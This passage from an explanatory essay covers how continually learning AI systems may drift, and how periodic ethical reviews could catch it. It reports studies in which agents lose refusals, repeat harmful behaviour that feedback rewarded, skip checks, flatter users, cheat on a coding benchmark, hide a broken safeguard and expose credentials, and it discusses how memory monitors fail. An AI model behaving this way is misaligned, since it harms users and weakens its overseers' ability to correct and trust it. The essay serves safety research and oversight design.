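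Somebody also has to recognise unacceptable help. Williams and colleagues tried to automate this with the filter in their experiment. It could detect encouragement to take drugs, but it often missed the subtler steering away from a booking. Human reviewers might do better with any one conversation, but they would also find slow influence hard to see, because each evening's transcript might show only that Bob asked for a video and the system found him one.

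## How a system's own goals can shift as it keeps learning

Training that changes what users want can also change the system. Goal drift is a gradual change in what a system in effect pursues, as it learns or its makers update it. The imagined assistant could begin the year giving honest advice and end it mostly trying to keep conversations pleasant, even though nobody at the company chose this and the stated objective stayed the same.

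Nobody can read a language model's goals directly from its weights, so researchers infer them from behaviour, which is hard to interpret. For example, an assistant that stops refusing dangerous requests may have acquired a new goal or only lost a habit. Most experiments so far show models losing habits or applying them in the wrong place.

### Forgetting safety training

Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that this can affect safety training too, because further learning can change the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests. Suppose a company retrains an assistant on thousands of good summaries of news articles. Each adjustment to the weights makes good summaries more likely.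 The examples include no dangerous requests, so nothing penalises an adjustment that also makes refusals less likely.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They tried all six possible orders, and both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than they had at the start. Much of the variation between orders appeared after the last task, so a safety check after the second task would have been a poor guide to the finished model's safety.

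Models that generate their own training data can also lose safe behavior they had learned. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Over 200 training steps, two 7-billion-parameter models gave fewer and fewer safe responses to harmful requests. This can happen even when the self-generated data contains nothing openly harmful. The researchers also tested an agent that operates a computer. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training itself, but did neither afterwards.

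Larger models may forget less. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes catastrophic forgetting as less of a problem than it was, because large models have more capacity and new learning interferes less with old. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) still lists accidental unlearning of safety training among the risks of continual learning.

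### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws. The models then responded in toxic and harmful ways to general prompts unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT‑4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the request presented the insecure code as educational, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the change. One plausible explanation is that the models learned something about the kind of assistant that would hand over such code without a warning.

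Narrow training can harm a model's alignment more on some questions than on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This might eventually help developers choose which questions to test. Changing the learning schedule did not help much, since the researchers found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general.

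Researchers chose the training data in these experiments for its faults. The results matter for a system that learns in use because nobody checks most of the data it will encounter. If the imagined assistant learned from a firm whose programmers routinely left passwords in their code, the company might expect it to pick up only bad programming habits.

### Learning from a badly designed job

People often take on the aims that their jobs reward. For example, a lawyer who bills by the hour may gradually become less honest about her time. A system that keeps learning while it works is under similar pressure, because it learns from whatever job it is doing.

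The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how continued learning could weaken an imagined coding assistant's refusals. Users who argue with a refusal are often honest. They may be security professionals testing their own systems, for example. If the assistant learns from users' satisfaction, it will learn that giving in usually satisfies them. Thousands of reasonable concessions could then make it more likely to give in to anyone, including people who are lying about their jobs.

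Shao and colleagues tested a similar problem in agents with memory. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they received. Leading models, including GPT‑5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often repeated whatever had scored well, even when it harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent whose record showed that reassurance had scored well told a person who had been shot to try deep breathing. On average, the models failed this way 71.8% of the time with the records and never without them. The researchers designed the records to encourage these failures, so the figure measures how susceptible the models are rather than how often they fail this way in practice.

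The change can be abrupt. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved steadily until round 60 and then became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

An agent's memory of past work can weaken its refusals even when the work and the feedback on it are unobjectionable. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, write down strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With these strategies available and no change to its weights, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

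Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, offer the explanation that agents apply lessons beyond the situations they came from. The researchers, from Princeton University and Anthropic, gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note to itself. In a later session, the agent had that note and a task with much higher stakes, such as a payment run in which a quick check would have revealed a problem.

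Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time without notes, but with notes Sonnet skipped it 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In the notes, a remark about one chore had become a general rule. Of 599 notes audited, 93% gave broader permission than the user had.

In one experiment, some users described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness. When given notes from those conversations, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. Notes from users who had been hurt by uncritical feedback had the opposite effect. With those notes, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. An assistant's opinion of a novelist's chapters could therefore depend on what he told it about his personal life several months earlier.

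The result closest to a changed goal came when users asked for speed on one task. Depending on the model, between 77% and 99% of the resulting notes recorded speed as a lasting goal, and only 32 of 575 notes tied it to the original task. The experiments used simulated tasks that the researchers had designed to expose harm, and mostly tested one company's models. The effects also varied by model. Notes from agents that had legitimately repaired outdated software tests raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

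### Merging several values into one

A system that can reflect on its values might also simplify them by coming to treat several values as special cases of one broader value, which AI safety researchers call value systematisation. Suppose the assistant has learned to be honest, to be kind and to respect people's choices. These values conflict when it writes to the novelist, so it looks for a principle to settle such cases and decides that all three matter because they prevent distress. It saves that conclusion in its notes, which gives it a reason to lie the next time honesty would cause distress.

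A system's goals might shift through its own reasoning, though this is conjecture. Working out how to reach a goal often involves asking whether some intermediate goal is worth pursuing, and a system that can question intermediate goals may come to question its main ones. Until recently, any conclusion it reached would have disappeared when the conversation ended, but a system with lasting memory can keep it.

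There are reasons to doubt that the change would be large or bad. A system might reflect only on its methods, or its training might have given it values that survive reflection. Most people who gain or lose a religion still want to help others, and change only their beliefs about how to do so. Simplifying values can also improve them, as when someone who cares about suffering in people realises that the same reasons apply to animals. The process is risky because developers cannot yet predict which simpler value a system would settle on.

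### Passing aims between copies

Companies run many copies of a model at once, and it would be wasteful for each copy to learn the same lesson separately. If the copies share a memory, one can write a note that thousands of others act on. A mistaken lesson from one customer would then affect people who had never dealt with that customer.

Liang and colleagues have shown one step of this process, in which a note from one session changed behaviour in another. Their result doesn't require the agent to have meant to influence its successors. It would be more worrying if selection then acted on such notes. Notes with instructions for later copies to keep them and pass them on will tend to outlast notes without, so a shared memory could fill up with aims that spread well, whether or not they are good for users. In the closest real cases, chatbot personas encouraged users to share prompts that recreated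 the same persona in other chats, but this still depended on people to pass on the text. Direct spread of goals through shared memory remains conjecture. It could also be hard to investigate. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that it becomes difficult to tell where a risk came from once it has passed through several successor systems.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

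Each of these routes is a way a single update can go wrong. In 2026 Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed a more general claim, the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that a system will tend towards misalignment if developers modify it repeatedly and choose the modifications using fixed and unreliable metrics.

An invented example shows why the metric being fixed could matter. Suppose one proposed update in ten contains a hidden fault in the assistant's values, and the company's test catches 90% of faulty updates and passes all the sound ones. The chance that a released update is faulty is

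(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1%. The chance of at least one fault after *n* releases is 1 − (1 − 0.011)^*n*. That is 12% after a year of monthly updates and 48% after five years. With an update every five hours, as in Cursor's cycle, it is almost 100% within a year. The faults accumulate because a test that missed a fault once will miss it every time.

Now suppose the company writes new questions for every release. Each new set has an independent 90% chance of catching any fault already in the system, and the company repairs any fault it catches. The chance that the current version is faulty then stays at about 1.2%, however many updates there have been. So drift in this example depends less on the number of updates than on whether the tests keep missing the same faults.

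The example treats faults as random. Real selection can be worse, because some faults raise the score, as flattery did when OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT‑4o's training. It can also be better, because later training may happen to repair an earlier fault and companies change their tests after failures, as OpenAI said it would by adding tests for sycophancy. If good values are stable enough for ordinary training to reinforce them, small faults might fade instead of accumulating, though nobody has shown that they do.

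An experiment by Shao and colleagues comes close to testing the hypothesis directly. They used an automatic method to redesign an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows, over 20 rounds, scoring each design on how well it solved coding problems. The winning design seemed harmless, as it only produced three answers and combined them. But the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and its success rate at writing such code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. This supports the hypothesis only in part, because the metric measured coding and not safety. A company that tested for both would catch some of the damage. The delayed decline in Kongsilp's simulated lives also fits the hypothesis, though those models were very small.

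### Why tests before release go out of date

A test before release examines a system with an empty memory or a short invented one. Months later, the weights may be the same while the notes that guide the system's behaviour are completely different. Evaluators could write a long artificial history, but they would struggle to reproduce how real events lead to one another. For example, a refund might earn a high rating and change how the system treats the next fifty customers.

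Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured how risk changes as an agent accumulates harmless memories. They first showed that simply counting mistakes over time is misleading. An email agent working through an Enron employee's real inbox made more and more mistakes as the company approached collapse, but so did an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

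The researchers changed only the agent's memory between tests. They saved the memory after every 200 interactions and asked the agent the same 40 questions each time, without letting it store anything from the test. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved unsafely with memory, the same model behaved safely without it, and the unsafe content came from the memory. In one type of violation, an assistant at a medical practice might answer a patient's question with details from another patient's records.

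Violations generally rose as memory grew. In the two simulated offices, memory designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while a design that mostly used recent material stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers picked questions that had caused problems in a pilot study. Randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend. The trend also persisted when the order of past interactions was shuffled, which suggests that the amount of stored material matters more than its sequence.

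Violations also rose with memory in agents that work inside a user's own computer, with access to files and passwords. The platform mattered as well as the model. GPT‑5.4 exposed secret credentials in 10% of tests on one platform and 30% on another. No agent in any configuration flagged its behaviour as unsafe. These failures are lapses of discretion, not new goals, but a test with an empty memory would have missed them.

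Evaluators can test a system over a history of interactions instead of on single replies. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that a system can look compliant at every turn while the longer pattern becomes unsafe. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends varying how often a user repeats a request, the order in which they reveal information, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. Even a long simulated history covers only one of the many ways a system's learning could develop, and a small early difference might lead to another.

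### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is to limit how far a system may change from the version that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting measurable bounds on drift and automatically re-evaluating a system that exceeds them. It is hard to choose what to measure, because a small change can have large effects, as the single refund did, while a large change may only add knowledge of a new programming library. A strict limit also prevents the system from learning much.

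Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a way to keep a model's behaviour stable as it learns new tasks. During training, they repeatedly revisited 500 safety examples and trained the model to keep its outputs on them close to the original model's. On Mistral, compliance with harmful requests ended 5.4 percentage points below its starting level, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 5.1 points. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that the same kind of method gave the best balance of safety and usefulness among those it compared on three small models, even when some of the training data was harmful. However, the method also preserves the original model's faults.

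Another option is to repeat the training that gave the system its intended character. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried this by training the model on the desired replies to the same 500 examples, and compliance with harmful requests fell by 51.1 points on Mistral. But refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose by 53.4 points. The imagined assistant might then refuse to tell a parent which household cleaners are poisonous. Performance on the three tasks hardly changed, so a company that measured only task performance would not have noticed. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports that too much added safety data makes models reject harmless questions.

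Repeating safety training afterwards may not fully reverse the damage either. When Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model extra safety training, its rate of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* argues that the reinforcement learning used to align models is too expensive to repeat. This is true of the full process, but a company with a short training cycle like Cursor's could include a little character training in every update.

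A third safeguard is to store what a system learns as readable text. Someone can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from a model's weights. Reviewers can also read what the system has kept. However, notes are easy to copy, and reading them may not reveal which ones are dangerous. Liang and colleagues found that a note's apparent breadth did not consistently predict how much harm it caused. The form of the memory also matters. In tests where a security safeguard was broken, Claude Sonnet 5 concealed the fault 82.3% of the time with its own notes, but only 0.8% with a raw transcript of the same earlier work. Transcripts were not always safe, since they also made agents skip checks before high-stakes actions.

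In Shao and colleagues' experiments, telling an agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules helped only partly. The Qwen coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% before it had any memories. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that inspects the memories an agent has retrieved before the agent answers. It caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% in a university office, but its accuracy scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. A company could instead restrict the agent to recent memories, but the agent could then forget older facts, such as a user's allergy.

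Companies can also save versions of a system at set intervals, including its memory, and test each one. More versions take more work to test, and a company that gives every user a personal memory could test only a sample. Repeated testing can also make the tests less reliable, because a system that learns from them may learn to pass without becoming any safer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem, because the agent cannot store anything from the test. But if the company uses the results to choose between versions, it can still select for good test scores. Another problem is that an AI evaluator may change along with the system it judges.

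Some tests may stay useful for longer than others. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* suggests checking that a system's answers stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A new tenancy law may change the correct advice about a rent dispute, but the advice should still not depend on whether the tenant sounds upset, and evaluators can check this without knowing the new law.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that researchers will eventually be able to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still intact. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal, and their results give reason for caution. The training that made Mistral refuse most harmful requests also changed this pattern more than the gentler method did. In Llama, refusals largely continued even after the researchers removed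 the pattern. A monitor that tracked only this pattern could have flagged the model that refused more harmful requests.

### How continual learning could help alignment

Continual learning could also make alignment easier to maintain. When a frozen model misbehaves in a situation its makers did not foresee, they can add an instruction or wait for the next version. They could train a continually learning system on that situation within hours, and the correction might carry over to similar cases better than an instruction would. Cursor's engineers can already do this with Composer, whose faults show up quickly. Methods that teach new skills well may not teach values equally well.

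Lasting memory may also make systems easier to question. A model without memory cannot explain what it did last month, because it has no record. One that keeps an honest and detailed record could explain why it began granting more refunds, and a reviewer could check that explanation against its notes. The reviewer might learn more about the system's priorities from the notes than from its answers, since the notes show what it kept. But this holds only while the notes accurately describe what guides its behaviour, and a system that has learned that reviewers read its notes might start writing them for reviewers.

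## What a periodic ethical review would have to do

An assistant's notes help a reviewer only if someone is assigned to read them. In an ethical review, people with the power to require changes regularly examine a deployed system's effects and aims. For the imagined assistant, the reviewers would combine the evidence on wellbeing, changing values and goal drift, and decide whether the company could continue as before.

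The design of such reviews has received less attention than testing before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) surveys unsolved problems at each stage of managing risks from the most capable systems, but leaves out monitoring and review to keep the survey manageable. Medicine has decades of experience with both, and much of this section borrows from it.

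### Four questions and the data they need

Reviewers have to ask whether the system's stated aim is still right, whether the system still pursues that aim, how it has affected people, and who bears any harm.

| Question | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Is the stated aim still right? | The written objective, the training signals and their weights, how people now use the system, what users and non-users want from it | The company holds most of it, but nobody knows what non-users want until someone asks them |
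| Does the system still pursue it? | Saved versions, test results over time, stored memories, records of what training rewarded | The company |
| What has happened to people? | Repeated surveys, and outcomes in health, schooling and work, for users and a comparison group | The company knows who used what, while schools, employers and health services hold most of the outcomes |
| Who bears the harm? | The same outcomes for each group of people, complaints, effects on non-users | Regulators, courts, charities and unions each hold a little |

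An aim can go out of date because people find new uses for a system, as OpenAI discovered when ChatGPT's users began asking for deeply personal advice. Under risk-management standards, organisations should state what a system is for. Ziosi and colleagues argue that with general-purpose AI they must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and find that most organisations do not list misuse systematically. If the assistant's stated aim is to answer questions accurately, and a third of its conversations are now about marriages, that aim may no longer be enough.

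To check whether the system still pursues its aim, reviewers can ask the January and December versions the same questions, with and without their stored memories. Reviewers should write some of the questions themselves and use new ones each year.

Reviewers also have to decide what would count as unfair before they see any results. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal courts to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica argued that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than others. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk whatever a defendant's race. Both claims fitted the data, but the two sides disagreed about which standard mattered. Similarly, suppose the assistant makes 3% of teenagers and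 1% of adults lonelier, but most of the people affected are adults because it has many more adult users. A company that had not chosen its measure beforehand could report whichever figure looked better.

### Why reviewers need a comparison group

Asking users may not reveal how a system has affected them, because it may also have influenced what they think of it. Bob, for example, would recommend his AI system after being converted, and Claude users' high ratings of misleading conversations suggested the same problem.

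Even accurate answers can mislead. Suppose users of the assistant rate their lives at 7.0 on average in January and 7.2 in December, and 85% say it has helped them. Over the same year, the average among people the company randomly assigned to go without it rises from 7.0 to 7.3, perhaps because jobs became easier to find. The best estimate is that the assistant lowered life satisfaction by 0.1 points, although most users correctly reported that their lives had improved.

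Drug trials have the same difficulty, and many of them use a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who regularly review the results during the trial. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US medicines regulator, explains when a comparison is essential. Doctors can sometimes attribute a rare, severe skin reaction to a drug from a single case. A heart attack in an elderly patient could have happened anyway, so somebody has to compare the rates in the treated and untreated groups. Similarly, one transcript would be enough evidence that the assistant told a user to take a fatal dose of a medicine, but no single case could show why its users were slowly losing touch with their friends.

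A company can form a comparison group by paying people to stop using its product, as in the deactivation trial, or by giving a new feature to a random half of its users first. The second method is cheaper, but it cannot reveal a harm that the old and new versions share. Neither method measures harm to people outside the trial, such as the flat-hunters who dropped down the queue when others used the assistant to write their applications. To measure that harm, the company would have to introduce the feature in some randomly chosen towns and compare everyone looking for a flat in each town, whether or not they used it. The trial would need many towns, because people in the same town share a housing market, so their results are not independent.

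### How many people a review needs

For a simple trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²,

where *d* is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from using a 5% significance test, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This gives

*d* = 0.1: 15.7 / 0.01 = 1,570 people per group
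*d* = 0.01: 15.7 / 0.0001 = 157,000 people per group.

Detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes a hundred times as many people. The deactivation trial found an effect of about 0.1 on loneliness. The earlier example, a 0.02-point fall in life satisfaction, is an effect of 0.01.

A university could recruit 3,140 people. Paying 157,000 people $40 a week to give up AI for a year would cost about $327 million, so an effect of 0.01 is realistically detectable only if the company builds random assignment into how it releases features. Reviewers can reduce the sample they need by also surveying people before the trial. If scores at the start and end correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the starting score cuts the sample by about half, from 1,570 to 800 per group, although dropouts increase the number needed.

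Harm concentrated in a small group is harder to find. Suppose the assistant lowers wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, but only among the 2% of users who are most easily swayed. The average over all users then falls by only 0.002 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 3.9 million people per group, or most of the assistant's users. Studying only the vulnerable users would again take just 1,570 per group, but reviewers would have to know who those users are, which is some of the most sensitive information a company could hold.

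A review that finds no significant harm should therefore state how much harm it could have missed. With 1,570 people in each group and an estimated effect of zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.07. This is good evidence against a large effect, but almost no evidence for or against an effect of 0.01.

### Looking at the results more than once

If the assistant was clearly harming people after a few months, nobody would want to wait a year for the final result. But every extra look at the data increases the risk of a false alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated this risk for two equally good treatments when researchers use the usual 5% threshold at each look. The chance of at least one false alarm is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. (Five separate tests would give 23%. The figure is lower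 here because each look includes the data from earlier ones.) A company that checked a dashboard every day and reacted whenever a result became significant would often be reacting to a false alarm.

The remedy is a stopping rule, which sets a stricter threshold for each look before the trial begins. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold every time. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is extremely strict at first, when there is little data, and relaxes later. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the general form of both, which is easiest to state in terms of *Z*, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. With *K* equally spaced looks, Pocock's rule stops the trial when *Z* passes a constant, and O'Brien and Fleming's stops it at look *k* when *Z* passes a different constant multiplied by √(*K*/*k*). For five looks, the constants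 are about 2.41 and 2.04, which correspond to these *p*-values:

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.0158 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.0158 | 0.0226 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0158 | 0.0413 |
| Chance of any false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock applied his rule to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The *p*-value was about 0.04, which would count as significant in a trial with a single analysis. It was above the corrected threshold of 0.0158, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the result would have been narrowly significant. Researchers therefore have to choose the rule in advance, so that they can't pick the one that gives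 the answer they want.

Correcting for repeated analyses requires only a slightly larger sample. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial on when to start dialysis in intensive care, allowed for three analyses with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. This raised the number of patients from 546 to 560. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports a similar increase for the kind of experiment software companies run, where one early look raises the maximum sample from 500 per group to at most 519.

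These rules guard against false alarms, but reviewers of the assistant should worry at least as much about missing real harm. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, they would act on the first look only if the harm were enormous. They could reasonably require stronger evidence to announce that the assistant is good for people than to warn that it is harmful. If a warning only led to closer investigation, a 14% chance of a false one might be acceptable. Reviewers should also name one main outcome beforehand, because testing 20 unrelated outcomes once each at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

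Pocock advised against showing interim results to the doctors running a clinical trial, since a promising but inconclusive difference can change how they behave. The FDA notes that the monitoring committee is often the only group that sees the interim comparison. An AI company's engineers could likewise start adjusting the assistant to improve its survey scores if they saw them during the trial. The comparison with medicine is limited because a drug stays the same during a trial, whereas the assistant changes every month. A year-long trial of the assistant therefore measures the effect of the company's whole process for updating it.

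### What research ethics boards can and cannot consider

In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) oversee federally supported research on people under rules known as the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. It can approve a study, reject it or demand changes. It reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, and can suspend a study that breaks the board's requirements or causes unexpected serious harm. The institution's managers can stop a study the board has approved, but cannot overrule a rejection.

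An AI company could copy most of this, along with a less well-known provision that requires boards to decide which projects need someone other than the researchers to confirm that nothing important has changed since the last review. This would matter for a system that learns, because a developer's assurance that it is essentially the same product would be very weak evidence.

The company could not copy the scope of a board's review. Under the same rules, a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks it weighs. A board reviewing an experiment in which the assistant helps people apply for flats would check that participants had consented and that their data were safe, but would not ask what happens to everyone else if millions of people apply this way. There is a case for this limit, because boards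 know a lot about protecting participants but have no special skill at predicting social change. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, nevertheless argues that boards should identify and try to reduce risks to living people who are directly exposed to research but are not participants.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Researchers at Stanford University created a separate panel in 2020 to cover what IRBs leave out. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Applicants to a large AI grant programme at the university had to describe in writing the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal, and the programme did not release the money until the process was complete.

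One project planned AI tutors trained partly to keep students engaged over the long term. Before the system was built, the panel saw that it could earn its reward by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those most likely to drop out, which is an example of the proxy problem. The researchers promised to work with experts in educational equity, test the tutors with diverse groups, and design them assuming a teacher would be in the room.

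The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for further work on all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported them all. In a survey of the small projects, 58% of respondents felt that the process had influenced their design, and all respondents were willing to go through it again. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* page gives 95% confidence intervals of 37% to 77% for the first figure and 87% to 100% for the second. The university's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2024), reports that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. Bias was a concern in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%.

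The results are encouraging but provide little evidence about harm. Nobody measured whether the finished projects did less damage than they would have done otherwise, which would be very hard to do. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 small projects answered the survey, and Bernstein and colleagues had not measured their attitudes beforehand. Some had applied for the grant partly because of the review. The review also happens mainly before the research, with a further check in researchers' annual grant reports, so it is better suited to judging whether an aim is right than to finding out what a system has done to people.

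### When to hold a review

A review can start on a scheduled date, when the system changes, or when something goes wrong. The Common Rule uses all three triggers. Researchers must report proposed changes and wait for approval, unless they have to act immediately to protect participants. They must also promptly report unexpected problems that put people at risk.

A fixed date is the only one of these triggers that works for harm nobody has noticed, but it can be slow. If a harm begins at a random point in the year and reviewers need three months to gather and analyse data, they will report it after nine months on average under an annual schedule. Quarterly reviews would cut that to four and a half months, since the data work would still take three.

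An annual review is too infrequent to keep up with individual models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, going by the dates of its system card, ARC Prize's test results, and reports from 9to5Mac and Reuters. That is a release every 35 days on average, or about ten a year. If reviewers had started work on Opus 5 on its release day and taken 60 days, they would have finished on the day Opus 5.5 replaced it at the top of the range. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, about 1,750 versions could come out between annual reviews.

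An annual review therefore cannot approve individual versions. It can judge things that change more slowly, such as the stated aim, the effects of a year's use, and whether the company's routine tests missed faults that later came to light. Each release still needs its own quicker checks. The FDA faces a similar problem with short drug trials, which may finish before a committee can usefully meet. It suggests planned pauses, for instance before researchers raise the dose. An AI company could release a new version to 1% of users and pause there until someone had looked at the results.

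Changes to the system make a better trigger for review if the company chooses the right ones. Continual learning changes the weights or the memory all the time, so a rule that covered every change would mean permanent review. Changes to the reward are much rarer, and the company always knows when it makes one. A rule that covered only reward changes would have prompted a review when OpenAI added users' thumbs up and thumbs down to GPT‑4o's training. It would miss faults that build up in memory while the reward stays the same, so agents with memory also need checks after a set amount of use, like the tests Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran after every 200 interactions.

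Reviews triggered by incidents happen fastest, but they catch only visible faults. GPT‑4o's flattery was obvious within two days, but a small rise in loneliness among users would not cause an incident and so would not trigger a review.

### Independence and access

The people who know most about an AI system usually work for the company that sells it. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the access each group typically has. Internal teams can inspect the model, the data and the training process. Trusted outside auditors get partial access, and regulators get partial or full access. Academics, campaigners and users can mostly only enter prompts and see the outputs. They can find out whether an assistant flatters people this way, but not which training reward caused the flattery.

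Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that outsiders should examine how a company built a system as well as how the system behaves. Their method includes interviews with everyone from managers to the people affected, and a rubric for judging each stage of the work. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts, who thought it promising. Such interviews about GPT‑4o might have identified the testers who felt that something was slightly off. But two pilots run by the people who designed the method are weak evidence that it would work on a chatbot with millions of users.

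Existing review committees vary in how independent they are. A drug company sets up its own monitoring committee, which should be independent of the company but can only recommend that a trial stop. An IRB can suspend a study, but the rules require only one outsider among its five or more members, and the others may all be colleagues of the researchers. Stanford's panel could recommend against a grant, but the funding programme made the final decision. *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) lists conflicts of interest among the subjects raised in comments on the regulator's draft. For the assistant, the most important protection is probably that the company cannot choose, pay and dismiss the reviewers by itself, because reviewers who need next year's contract have a reason to find only small problems.

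### Privacy and the people affected

To learn whether the assistant harms people, reviewers would ideally link what users told it with what later happened to their health, work and friendships. The resulting file would be more intimate than most medical records, and a leak would do the most harm to the users at greatest risk. Bringing in independent reviewers makes a leak more likely, since each outsider with access is another way for the data to get out.

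Reviewers can avoid reading most conversations by having software classify them and report only totals, as in Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, though the classifier's mistakes can make the totals wrong. Outside researchers can also recruit volunteers who agree to share their conversations and answer surveys for a year. The volunteers will not be typical, and people who are ashamed of what they tell the assistant are the least likely to join. A common privacy safeguard is to withhold figures for very small groups, but this can hide harm concentrated in those groups, which an average over all users also misses. No arrangement gives reviewers everything they need and users complete privacy, but the company should at least ask people before it links their conversations to outside records.

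People who bear the harm should also have some say in what reviewers look for, because specialists can overlook effects that are obvious to a teacher or a tenant. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members from Stanford's panel an obvious limitation, and commenters on the regulator's draft also discussed patient representation. One member of the public on a panel of academics may have little influence, and cannot speak for 40 million people who do not use the assistant. Letting outside groups trigger a review might help more. For example, if a tenants' association showed that landlords were receiving thousands of near-identical applications, the reviewers would have to investigate and publish an answer.

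### Whether review becomes paperwork

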